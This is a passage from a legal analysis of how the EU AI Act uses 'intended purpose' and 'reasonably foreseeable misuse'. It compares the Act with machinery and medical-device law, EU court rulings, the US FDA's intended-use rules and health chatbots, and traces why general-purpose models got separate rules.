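# Intended purpose, foreseeable misuse and the split between models and systems in AI law

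## The legal terms and how the AI Act is arranged

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages up to August 2028. Most of the Act works like product-safety law, in that a company's duties depend on what its product is for. A separate part covers general-purpose AI models, which are large trained models, mainly language models, that many different products run on. The duties in that part depend on what the model can do.

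Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and offers it to the public as a chatbot. A software company builds the same model into a tool that ranks CVs for employers, and a toy maker puts it into a talking bear. All three products use the same model, but their legal positions differ widely. The laboratory must tell people that the chatbot is a machine and mark its output as artificial. It has to do little else for the chatbot unless it offers it for a sensitive use. The software company has a long list of duties because recruitment is among the Act's high-risk uses. The toy maker's duties depend on toy-safety law and on whether a fault in the model could hurt a child. The laboratory also has duties for the model itself, which stay the same whichever product the model is used in.

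### Purpose and misuse

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines the two terms that matter most here. Intended purpose, in Article 3(12), is "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", the provider being, roughly, the company that makes the system and supplies it under its own name. The definition includes the context and conditions of use, and it bases the purpose on the provider's instructions, sales and promotional material, statements and technical documentation. A plan that the provider never wrote down or announced does not count, and on the wording, neither does what customers actually do with the product.

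Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. The definition doesn't require wrongdoing. A manager who pastes applications into a chatbot that its maker sells only as a writing aid is misusing it in the legal sense, even with good intentions. The other systems may themselves be AI systems, so misuse can also arise from two programs interacting, without any unusual human behaviour. Both "intended purpose" and "reasonably foreseeable misuse" came into the Act from older product law, including law on machines and medical devices.

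Misuse is thus outside the intended purpose by definition, as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states explicitly. Because the provider writes the intended purpose, it also decides what counts as misuse. If the laboratory advertises its chatbot to personnel departments, ranking applicants is an intended purpose and the high-risk duties apply. Ranking applicants is misuse if the laboratory instead describes the chatbot as a writing aid and rules out recruitment.

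The draft guidelines limit this freedom. If a provider presents a system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising or examples promote it. In the Commission's reading, a foreseeable use can therefore become part of the intended purpose if the provider fails to exclude it, but counts as foreseeable misuse, outside that purpose, if the provider excludes it properly.

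A court might not accept the first of these effects. Article 3(12) refers to a use that the provider has specified, and the draft comes close to treating a provider's silence as specifying a use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission's web page for the text, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described it as a draft in early September 2026, after the public consultation had closed on 23 July.

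### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

Under Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can affect a physical or virtual environment. It may adapt after release but does not have to.

The Act has no matching definition of an AI model and defines only the general-purpose kind, as the law firm Freshfields points out. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model shows significant generality, can competently do many distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many systems and applications. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before their release on the market. The European Commission also quotes two of the Act's recitals, which explain the Act but create no duties. Recital 98 gives a rough measure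 of size, under which a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) should count as general if it was trained at scale on a large amount of data. Recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example.

A model needs other parts before anyone can use it as a product. Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI*, a fact sheet from New Zealand's innovation agency, lists hardware, software and a user interface among them. Under Article 3(66), the finished product is a general-purpose AI system if it runs on a general-purpose model and can itself serve a variety of purposes. The European Commission's *Recital 100* adds that this variety should come from the integration of the model. The chatbot clearly fits. The CV tool contains the same model, but it is not a general-purpose system if it can only rank applicants. The bear is harder to place, because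 if it will discuss whatever a child brings up, it arguably serves many purposes too. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have no category of their own, and the European Commission considers that the definitions of system and general-purpose model already cover them.

The definitions of intended purpose and of misuse both refer to the use of an AI *system*, and neither mentions models. Under the Act, a model on its own has no intended purpose and therefore no misuse in the sense of Article 3(13). This helps to explain why the legislators gave models separate rules with a different trigger.

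Duties under the Act depend partly on whether someone is a provider or a deployer. A provider (Article 3(3)) develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether for money or free of charge. Placing on the market means the first supply in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A deployer (Article 3(4)) uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use.

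In the example, the laboratory is the provider of both the model and the chatbot. The software company is the provider of the CV tool, and under the Act it is also a downstream provider because it integrates a model into a system. An employer who ranks applicants with the tool is a deployer. The applicants and the parent who buys the bear are neither providers nor deployers. Nor is a private person who uses the chatbot at home, even for something harmful. Other law, such as criminal law, may well apply to that person, but the AI Act can prevent the misuse only through a provider.

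### Four groups of rules

The Act's main duties fall into four groups. One product can come under several of them at once.

| Group | What triggers the rules | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | The system, or someone's use of it, matches one of nine listed practices | Eight since 2 February 2025; the ninth from 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems (Article 6) | The intended use is on the list in Annex III, or the system is a regulated product under Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party check | Annex III from 2 December 2027; Annex I from 2 August 2028 |
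| Transparency duties (Article 50) | The system interacts with people, generates synthetic content, recognises emotions or categorises people biometrically | Since 2 August 2026; for some older generative systems, marking of output from 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models (Chapter V) | The model is general enough; more duties follow if it poses systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

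*AI Act*, the European Commission's public overview of the law, lists nine prohibitions, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth is new and covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. For companies that supply such systems, this prohibition depends expressly on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse.

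The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two routes to high-risk status. The one that applies to the CV tool is through Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment and credit. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never covers a system that profiles people, and ranking candidates by their personal data will usually involve profiling.

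The bear falls under the other route, through Annex I, a list of EU product safety laws that includes the rules on toys. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system in a toy qualifies by this route only if it meets two conditions. The system must itself be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and that product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment, a check by an independent body before sale.

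A component can meet the first condition either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce a danger, or because its failure would endanger people or property. The provider controls the first by stating a purpose, but has less control over the second. One of the Commission's examples is software that tunes the flame in a household gas appliance. Its purpose is fuel efficiency, but it counts as a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. A toy bear's conversation function has no safety purpose either, so its status would depend on what happens when the model malfunctions. Under the draft, malfunctions can include incorrect outputs, and harms to health can include serious psychological trauma. A conversation function whose answers could lead a child into danger would therefore arguably qualify as a safety component.

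On the second condition, the law firm William Fry reads the draft as ruling out one way that some manufacturers had hoped to avoid the high-risk class. On this reading, a toy maker cannot take its system out of that class just by following harmonised standards and checking its own product.

Transparency duties depend on what a system does. A commentary on the Act, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, links the rule for chatbots to the risk of impersonation and deceit. These duties can apply to a system that is not high-risk, such as the chatbot in the example.

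Systemic risk is the other important term for models. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", which under Article 3(64) are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to such things as public health and security. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. A provider whose model poses such a risk must, among other things, assess and mitigate it, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) summarises.

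Who supervises also depends on the split between model and system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment known as the AI Omnibus, gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions that include regulated products. The AI Office would therefore normally supervise the laboratory's chatbot, while national authorities would supervise the independent company's CV tool and the bear. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on the model itself.

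### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Under the original timetable, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* reproduces, the Act would have applied in general from 2 August 2026, with the Annex I duties a year later. The 2026 amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Its recitals give two reasons, late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than the legislators expected. The amendment also gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing new systems, by 2 August 2027. The European Union also largely exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act and told the Commission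 to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The dates for the model rules did not change. These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but the original text delayed Article 101, on fines for model providers, by another year. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* therefore lists 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for models. In autumn 2026, the Commission can enforce the laboratory's duties for its model, while the software company's high-risk duties for its CV tool are still more than a year away.

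Some systems may remain exempt from the high-risk duties for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. If one copy was lawfully sold before that date, the exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A CV tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could in principle stay exempt permanently, although software seldom stays unchanged for long. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, and the prohibitions apply to all systems regardless of when they went on sale.

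### Harms between the two sets of rules

Under Article 6, a system is high-risk only if its provider intended a listed use or the system belongs to a regulated product. Foreseeable misuse alone is not enough. The additional duties for the most capable models cover only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Many harms could fit neither description. For example, a general chatbot might rank job applicants unfairly when used against its provider's instructions. That use is not its intended purpose, and a much weaker model might rank them just as unfairly. A prohibition or a transparency duty may still apply to some of these harms, and so may laws outside the AI Act, such as those on product liability. But neither of the Act's two main methods, regulation by purpose and regulation by capability, clearly makes anyone responsible for preventing them. Image generators, chatbots that advise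 voters and autonomous agents all raise the question of who must act on such harms.

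## Machines and medical devices: purpose and misuse in product-safety law

European legislators used intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in product law long before the AI Act. Machinery law shows the misuse test most clearly, because factory operators often bypass safety devices that slow them down. The purpose test matters more in medical device law, because a manufacturer's stated purpose for a product can decide whether that law applies at all.

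### An operator in a hurry

The Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) has applied since December 2009. Its first version dates from 1989, according to the European Commission's *Guide to application of the Machinery Directive 2006/42/EC* (2023). The Directive defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as using a machine "in a way not intended in the instructions for use" where this may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Directive on 20 January 2027. It keeps the definition and extends it to related products, such as lifting accessories and separately sold safety components.

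The AI Act's definition has the same structure as the machinery definition, but it refers to "reasonably foreseeable" instead of "readily predictable" behaviour and adds interaction with other systems. It is unclear whether the first change lowers the threshold. Engineers do have a settled idea of what the machinery wording covers. ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, gives examples that are mostly ordinary failings, some of them deliberate, including carelessness, reflex reactions when something goes wrong, taking the "line of least resistance" and yielding to pressure to keep a machine running.

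Manufacturers must plan for such behaviour. In recital 12 to the Directive, the European Union relates the use of machinery to its intended purpose "or for a purpose which can reasonably be foreseen". A summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, likewise lists foreseeable misuse among the things that a manufacturer has to take into account. The Directive's annex then sets an order for the manufacturer's response:

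1. Remove the danger, or reduce it as far as possible, through the design of the machine.
2. Protect people from the dangers that remain, with guards or other protective devices.
3. Tell users about the risks that are left, and about any training or protective equipment they need.

The order is binding. A manufacturer may not print a warning about a danger that it could have designed out or guarded against.

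Suppose an operator loads a metalworking press by hand. A gate covers the opening, and a switch on the gate stops the press from moving until the gate is closed. Opening and closing the gate takes a few seconds per piece, and the operator is paid by output. He tapes a spare magnet to the switch so that the press runs with the gate open. The instructions forbid this, so it is misuse. It is also readily predictable, because the magnet is cheap and saves him time.

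The manufacturer should have begun with the design. An automatic feed would keep hands out of the press, and a narrower opening might keep fingers out. If hand-loading has to stay, the next step is the guard, which under the Directive must not be easy to bypass. A coded switch that responds only to its own magnet would prevent the operator's trick, and a switch mounted out of reach might too. The manufacturer can also reduce the operator's reason for bypassing the gate, for example by making it open by itself after each stroke. For setting-up work that needs an open gate, the Directive allows a special operating mode under strict conditions, including that dangerous movements stop when the operator releases the control. The manual comes last. It should warn against bypassing the gate because, under the Directive, instructions should cover wrong uses that experience has shown might occur.

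The manufacturer has to anticipate only some kinds of misuse. ISO 14119, the standard on switches of this kind, asks designers to consider people who defeat a switch by hand or with readily available objects, such as tape, wire, coins, spare keys and everyday tools. An electrician who rewires the control cabinet would probably fall outside that group. The limit is not sharp, though, and if users of a machine were known to rewire its cabinet, the manufacturer would have to consider that too.

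The operator's conduct neither cancels the manufacturer's duty nor makes the operator a manufacturer. Under the new Regulation, someone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, but the definition of a substantial modification is narrow. The manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned the change, and the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changes to the existing safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. A taped magnet is unlikely to meet these conditions. The employer has separate duties under workplace law, and EU member states may add rules that protect workers, as long as those rules do not allow changes to the machine that conflict with the Regulation.

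Misuse also affects how machinery law classifies machines. Under Article 6 of the new Regulation, the Commission decides which categories of machine to put on a list for stricter checks before sale. In judging the probability and severity of harm, it must consider the hazard in both intended use and foreseeable misuse, how often and for how long people would be exposed in either case, and harm that such misuse has already caused. A type of machine can therefore be listed partly because people misuse it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, foreseeable misuse alone does not make an individual system high-risk.

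### The Blue Guide and general product safety

Many product groups besides machinery have their own EU safety law. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, last revised in 2022, explains the features these laws share and is influential but not binding. According to the guide, a product's intended use comes either from the information supplied by whoever places it on the market or from its ordinary use, as determined by its design and construction. Manufacturers should also consider how an average user would reasonably think of using the product. In the guide's example, amateurs may end up using a tool meant for professionals, so its design and instructions must allow for them.

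The second source has no direct counterpart in the AI Act, whose definition of intended purpose refers only to what the provider specifies. Under the *Blue Guide*, a hammer's intended use would be hammering even if its maker described it as an ornament. The draft high-risk guidelines bring the AI Act somewhat closer to the *Blue Guide*'s older approach, because they would treat some foreseeable uses as intended.

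Some product laws limit foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour. The definitions in machinery law and the AI Act do not contain the word "lawful", so a provider cannot argue from the definition alone that a use falls outside Article 3(13) because it is unlawful.

The General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, has applied since 13 December 2024. It covers consumer goods that have no specific safety law, as well as risks that a more specific law leaves out. A product is safe if it presents no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, under "normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". The test doesn't separate use from misuse. Relevant factors include who will use the product, with particular attention to children and older people, and whether its appearance invites uses its designers didn't intend. Any learning or predictive functions are also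 relevant.

Recital 166 of the AI Act describes the General Product Safety Regulation as a safety net for AI systems that are related to products and are not high-risk. The Regulation should work well for a lamp or a talking toy bear. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that people use through a web page, because it defines a product as an "item" and lawyers disagree on how far that word extends to software with no physical form.

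### When purpose decides whether a law applies

For a machine, purpose and misuse mostly determine how much the manufacturer must do. A press is machinery because it has linked, moving parts and a drive, joined for a specific application, and the manufacturer cannot change that by calling it something else. The legal definition of a medical device, however, depends on the product's purpose, so a statement such as "not for medical use" can take a product outside medical-device law. Under machinery law, the same statement would count as a warning, which is the weakest kind of protection.

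The Court of Justice of the European Union examined such a product in *Brain Products* (Case C-219/11), decided on 22 November 2012. The Dutch company BioSemi sold ActiveTwo, a system that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. According to Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), the system was not designed for diagnosis or treatment, and researchers used it to study cognition. A German competitor, Brain Products, asked the German courts to stop the sale of ActiveTwo because BioSemi had not certified it as a medical device.

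The wording of the Medical Devices Directive of 1993 supported Brain Products. The directive listed several purposes that made a product a medical device. Some mentioned disease, injury or handicap, but Brain Products relied on one that did not. It covered products for "investigation" of a "physiological process", a phrase that Building Better Healthcare's *Court ruling on medical device classification closes regulatory loophole* also quotes. Recording brain waves is plainly such an investigation. The German Federal Court of Justice asked whether that was enough, or whether the maker must also intend a medical purpose.

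The EU court required a medical purpose. It relied in part on a 2007 amendment to the Directive, whose recitals state that general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because someone uses it in a healthcare setting, and it reasoned that the same had to hold for other products. Hospital Pharmacy Europe, a trade publication, carried a comment that a more literal reading would have turned toothbrushes and false nails into medical devices. According to William Fry's *Advocate General clarifies definition of medical devices*, the Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had also argued that a research instrument could never be certified or sold if it were classed as a medical device, because certification requires a maker to weigh a device's risks against its benefits to patients, and a research instrument has no patients to benefit.

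ActiveTwo thus stayed outside the Directive, although it records the kinds of signal that neurologists and cardiologists read. Being technically able to serve a medical purpose was not enough. The court did not decide whether a product is a medical device when its only plausible use is medical but its maker denies that use. The Advocate General thought it must be, whatever the maker calls it. The comment in Hospital Pharmacy Europe warned manufacturers that the courts had yet to decide this point.

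*Snitem* (Case C-329/16), decided in 2017, concerned software for doctors who prescribe drugs. A French decree required makers to have such software certified under a national scheme from January 2015. Snitem, a trade association, and Philips France challenged the decree before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. They argued that some of this software was already a medical device with a CE marking, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules, and that a member state could not demand a second approval. Unusually, the industry wanted its software classed as a medical device, because this would protect it from national rules.

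The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) considered the purpose of the software and the way it acts. The Court repeated from *Brain Products* that use in a medical context is not enough and that the purpose "defined by the manufacturer" must be specifically medical. It found that software has a medical purpose if it checks a particular patient's data against the drugs a doctor is considering and looks for harmful combinations or excessive doses. Software that only stores or transmits records has no medical purpose, and neither does a program that tells the doctor the name of the generic version or one that displays the contraindications the drug's maker has already listed.

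The French court had also asked whether it mattered that the software never touches the patient, and the Court held that it did not. The Court reasoned that the legislature had added software to the definition in 2007 because of its purpose, and that requiring direct action on the body would have excluded much of the software the legislature meant to cover. The prescription checker was therefore a medical device, and once it had its CE marking it could circulate throughout the EU without further approval. The ruling applied to each function separately, so if a program has a medical module and a billing module, only the medical module needs the marking, and the manufacturer must identify the boundary between them.

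The Court stated that the manufacturer defines the purpose, but it inferred the purpose largely from what the software did. A manufacturer's statements usually match the product's function, but the reasoning is difficult to apply when they conflict.

The Court dealt with one version of that problem on 2 July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach* (Case C-427/24), where it held that a blank hospital wristband was not a medical device under the Medical Devices Regulation, which has replaced the 1993 Directive. The manufacturer had advertised the wristband as good for patient safety, and the dispute began with a claim for an injunction in the Regional Court of Bochum, as Osborne Clarke reports. Bird & Bird's *Is your healthcare AI tool a medical device* explains that the advertising connected the wristbands with correct identification and fewer medication errors, but that a wristband without a patient's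 details on it performs no medical function. Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device* derives a two-part test from the judgment, under which the manufacturer must have indicated a medical purpose for the product and the product must objectively perform a medical function.

So medical-sounding advertising does not turn an ordinary product into a medical device. Heuking (2026), another law firm, expects manufacturers to remain free to cite patient safety and error rates when they advertise to hospitals. Sidley connects the ruling with *Snitem* and considers it helpful for software and AI tools whose status is doubtful. But the manufacturer in the wristband case overstated what its product did. A health chatbot raises the opposite problem because it may do more than its maker claims. A test that requires both elements seems to help a company that disclaims a medical purpose.

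A case from June 2026 suggests that a manufacturer's sales material can limit this advantage. *Dürr Dental* (Case C-10/24) concerned compressors that supply air for dental treatment. According to reuschlaw's *CJEU*, the instructions and website presented them as accessories to a medical device, but the manufacturer's declaration of conformity placed them under a different law. Simmons & Simmons' *CJEU clarifies MDR distributor due diligence* says that a distributor may have reason to suspect that something is wrong if a product is obviously meant for treating patients but its paperwork refers only to the Machinery Directive. If the error is obvious, the distributor must not sell the product. The manufacturer must accept the legal consequences of everything it writes about a product, including on its website.

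### Intended use in the United States

American law also defines a medical device by its intended use, but it allows a wider range of evidence. Under 21 CFR 801.4, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised in August 2021, intended use means the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA may infer that intent from the product's design or composition, the circumstances in which they distribute it, and what they or their representatives say, including in advertising and conversation.

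The last of these can be enough even without any words. *United States v. Travia* (2001) concerned the parallel concept for drugs. The defendants sold balloons of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, at a rock concert. Nobody had advertised a use, but the court accepted that the setting could show what the sellers intended.

It is harder to decide whether a company's knowledge of how customers use its product shows that it intends that use. Until 2021, the FDA's rule required a manufacturer that knew of another use to provide adequate labelling for it. Manufacturers objected that doctors may lawfully prescribe approved products for unapproved, or "off-label", uses, and that a company can hardly avoid finding out. The FDA removed the requirement and specified that a firm is not treated as intending a new use of an authorised device "based solely on" its knowledge that healthcare providers prescribe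 or use it that way. The same applies to devices that are exempt from the usual notification before sale.

Knowledge of an unapproved use still counts as evidence alongside other facts, such as a design feature that serves only that use or a sales team that visits the doctors concerned. The protection covers only devices that are already lawfully on the market as devices, and only uses by healthcare providers. If a company has never sought authorisation and knows that ordinary consumers use its product for a medical purpose, the wording of the limit doesn't cover it. The FDA could then argue from that knowledge, though its case would be stronger with other evidence.

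| | EU medical-device law | US rule on intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intention counts | The manufacturer's | That of those responsible for the labelling, judged objectively |
| Main evidence | Label, instructions, sales material and statements, clinical evaluation | The same kinds of statement, plus design and circumstances of sale |
| Role of function | The product must perform a medical function; function alone may not suffice | Design is direct evidence of intent |
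| Role of known other uses | None in the definition | Relevant, but not sufficient alone for authorised devices that healthcare providers use in other ways |

### Health chatbots that are "not for diagnosis"

In January 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health. According to the announcement, the product supports medical care without replacing it and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". OpenAI suggested using it to understand recent test results, prepare for appointments, plan diet and exercise, and compare insurance options. OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. At launch, it did not offer the product in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

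OpenAI's general usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The company has stated a non-medical purpose and excluded the medical one in its terms, as a careful manufacturer would do to keep a product out of the medical class.

Those statements would matter under EU law if the product were sold there. The Medical Devices Regulation excludes general-purpose software, even when it is used in healthcare settings, and software for lifestyle and well-being. But its definition of a device covers preventing, monitoring and predicting disease as well as diagnosing and treating it, and OpenAI's disclaimer names only two of the listed purposes. Suppose a user with diabetes connects two years of blood-sugar readings and asks what has changed. Helping with that question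 looks much like monitoring a disease, and the user could reasonably have understood the product's promotion to invite that use.

The reasoning in *Snitem* supports the same view. A chatbot that explains what cholesterol is resembles a reference library, but one that compares a user's own cholesterol result with a reference range and explains what the difference may mean for that user is interpreting data about a particular person. The EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national experts, draws a similar distinction in its software guidance, MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025. Software may qualify as a medical device if it has a medical purpose and does more with data than store, send or search it, for the benefit of an individual patient. The function of ChatGPT Health probably meets the objective half of the *Diagramm Halbach* test. The dispute would be over the stated purpose,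 where the disclaimer gives OpenAI a respectable case, though the company's own examples weaken it.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency said in 2023 that a language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer directs it only at general purposes and makes no medical claims. A model that a developer adapts for medical purposes, or directs towards them, is likely to be one. On this approach, ordinary ChatGPT is fairly unlikely to count as a medical device. A separate health product that invites people to connect their medical records is more likely to count, because its developer has directed it at health, though perhaps not at medicine.

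In the United States, a company in OpenAI's position has two obvious exemptions to consider. Congress has excluded certain software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it serves healthcare professionals, so a chatbot for patients does not qualify. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on such software keeps that condition. The other exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The FDA's guidance on general wellness products, also revised in January 2026, applies a similar idea to low-risk products. Diet and exercise plans fit this exemption well, but explaining an abnormal blood test does not fit easily, if at all.

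The FDA would weigh the disclaimer alongside other evidence. Against it, the agency could cite the suggested uses and the connection to medical records, which is a design feature. It could also cite OpenAI's own figure for weekly health questions, because the 2021 limit on treating a company's knowledge as evidence of intended use does not cover unauthorised devices or use by consumers. Even then, the FDA might choose not to act. Under its policy on device software, it does not intend to enforce device requirements for some low-risk functions, including programs that take a checklist of symptoms and return a list of possible conditions with advice on when to see a doctor. A chatbot that holds an open conversation about a person's records goes further than a checklist, and it is hard to predict how much further the FDA would tolerate.

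The disclaimer therefore probably helps the company more in Europe than in the United States, although the European regime has the stricter reputation. Once a product is a medical device, the EU Regulation requires the manufacturer to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The most predictable misuse of a wellness chatbot is surely that people will ask it whether they are ill and act on the answer. Oddly, if the disclaimer keeps the chatbot from counting as a medical device, that requirement does not apply. Under machinery law, by contrast, a maker of presses remains responsible for the taped magnet however firmly the manual forbids it. General product-safety law may fill part of the gap, and a person who is harmed may have a claim for compensation, but neither requires approval before sale.

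### Safety components and Article 6(1) of the AI Act

The AI Act builds on these product laws through Article 6(1), under which an AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product. A component can qualify either because of its purpose or because its failure would cause danger. These two routes can be called the function limb and the failure limb.

Machinery law defines safety components much more narrowly than the AI Act does, because a part must meet every condition in the definition. Under Article 3(3) of the new Machinery Regulation, a safety component must serve a safety function, its failure must endanger people, and a company must place it on the market independently. The machine must also be able to work without it, or with an ordinary part in its place. The European Commission says in its draft high-risk guidelines that only the AI Act's definition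 matters for the AI Act. The press from the earlier example shows how far the two definitions can differ.

| AI system on the press | Safety component under machinery law? | AI Act, function limb | AI Act, failure limb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera that stops the press when it sees a hand, built in by the press maker | No, because it is not sold independently | Yes | Yes |
| The same camera, sold separately as an add-on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
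| Program that speeds up loading, and whose fault could start a stroke too early | No, because it has no safety function | No | Yes |
| Program that reports energy use | No | No | No |

The loading program qualifies because its failure could be dangerous, even if its maker truthfully describes it as a productivity tool in every document. The European Commission gives similar examples, including software that times the closing of lift doors, lane assistance sold as a comfort feature, and a farm system that aims chemical sprays to save on chemicals but could spray someone nearby. A program that recommends music in a connected toy does not qualify, and neither does a thermostat if the worst outcome of a fault is a cold room or a high bill. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial or reputational harm does not count.

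The 2026 amendment changed the definition of "safety component" in Article 3(14), though by less than its recitals might suggest. Legislators were concerned that the original text could cover too many systems, so the European Union added a sentence under which a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety. The sentence closely follows the interpretation in the Commission's draft guidelines, which date from two months earlier and still quote the old definition. The provider's stated purpose now expressly determines whether a component has a safety function. The amendment did not change the wording that covers components whose failure would endanger people or property.

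A new Article 6(1a) then excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. That exclusion alone might have covered the loading program and the lift doors, but under Article 6(1b) a system still qualifies as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

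The new paragraphs may leave a gap for risks to property. The definition in Article 3(14) refers to the health and safety "of persons or property", whereas Article 6(1b) mentions only health and safety. A program that adjusts the press solely for efficiency, and whose fault could wreck the machine but not hurt anyone, meets the failure limb of the definition. Article 6(1a) appears to exclude it, however, and Article 6(1b) may not bring it back. A court could also read the shorter phrase as shorthand for the longer one, since recital 7 of the amendment still refers to property.

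The amendment excludes products that need third-party assessment solely because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. This exclusion does not cover hand-loaded metal presses, which are on the Machinery Regulation's list of categories that require stricter checks. Their manufacturers may still assess them internally if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission considers that, as with toys, this option does not affect whether a product is classed as high-risk. Recital 20 of the amendment fits that view because it preserves the option for products in which "a high-risk AI system is embedded".

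The loading program would therefore be high-risk, but its maker's duties would come from machinery law, because the 2026 amendment exempts machinery. Medical devices remain subject to the AI Act's duties, including the duty to manage risks from foreseeable misuse.

The failure limb covers malfunction, which is distinct from misuse. If an operator ignores a working camera, the system has not failed. If he hangs his jacket over the lens and the camera reports that the area is clear, its output is wrong, and the European Commission accepts that outside influences can cause a malfunction. The Commission also notes that smart door locks and child locks may qualify depending on "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", especially where children are concerned. Predictable human behaviour can therefore affect the classification, provided it leads the system to fail.

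Whether a health chatbot is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act depends on medical-device law. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or higher, which requires an outside assessment. A chatbot in one of those classes would also be high-risk under the AI Act. If its disclaimer keeps it outside medical-device law and it is not part of some other regulated product, Article 6(1) does not apply. This is so even if the chatbot wrongly tells a user that his chest pain is indigestion and he stays at home because of it. The error endangers his health, as the failure limb requires, but the chatbot is not a component of any regulated product.

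## Drafting the AI Act, 2021 to 2024: why models got separate rules

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. As in medical-device law, most duties in the proposal depended on the purpose a provider intended for its product. But some AI systems already had no single purpose. Outside developers could use GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in June 2020, for almost any task involving text. Legislators did not agree on how a law based on purpose should treat such technology until December 2023, and their successive drafts differed mainly on who should carry the duties.

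The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, which consists of ministers from the member states, each amend a Commission proposal, and both must approve the final text. They often settle their differences in trilogues, which *Taxonomy to Regulation* (Arda, 2024) describes as informal meetings between the two institutions and the Commission. One member state at a time holds the Council's presidency for six months and drafts the Council's compromise texts.

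### The Commission's proposal

The proposal already had the final Act's two routes to high-risk status, through regulated products and the uses listed in Annex III. It had no rules for general-purpose AI. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' associations, later cited that omission as an argument against adding any.

This worked well enough for a product with a stated purpose. The company that sold a CV-ranking tool would have been its provider and had the duties for high-risk systems, even if a laboratory had trained the underlying model. But the company would also have been responsible for the quality of training data it had never seen. The only call for suppliers of pre-trained models to cooperate was in a non-binding recital.

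The proposal worked less well if an employer ranked applicants with the laboratory's ordinary chatbot, a use the laboratory had not intended. Under Article 28 of the proposal, a user who changed a system's purpose became a provider only if the system was already high-risk. The chatbot was not, so probably nobody would have had the high-risk duties.

### The Council: from no purpose to every possible purpose

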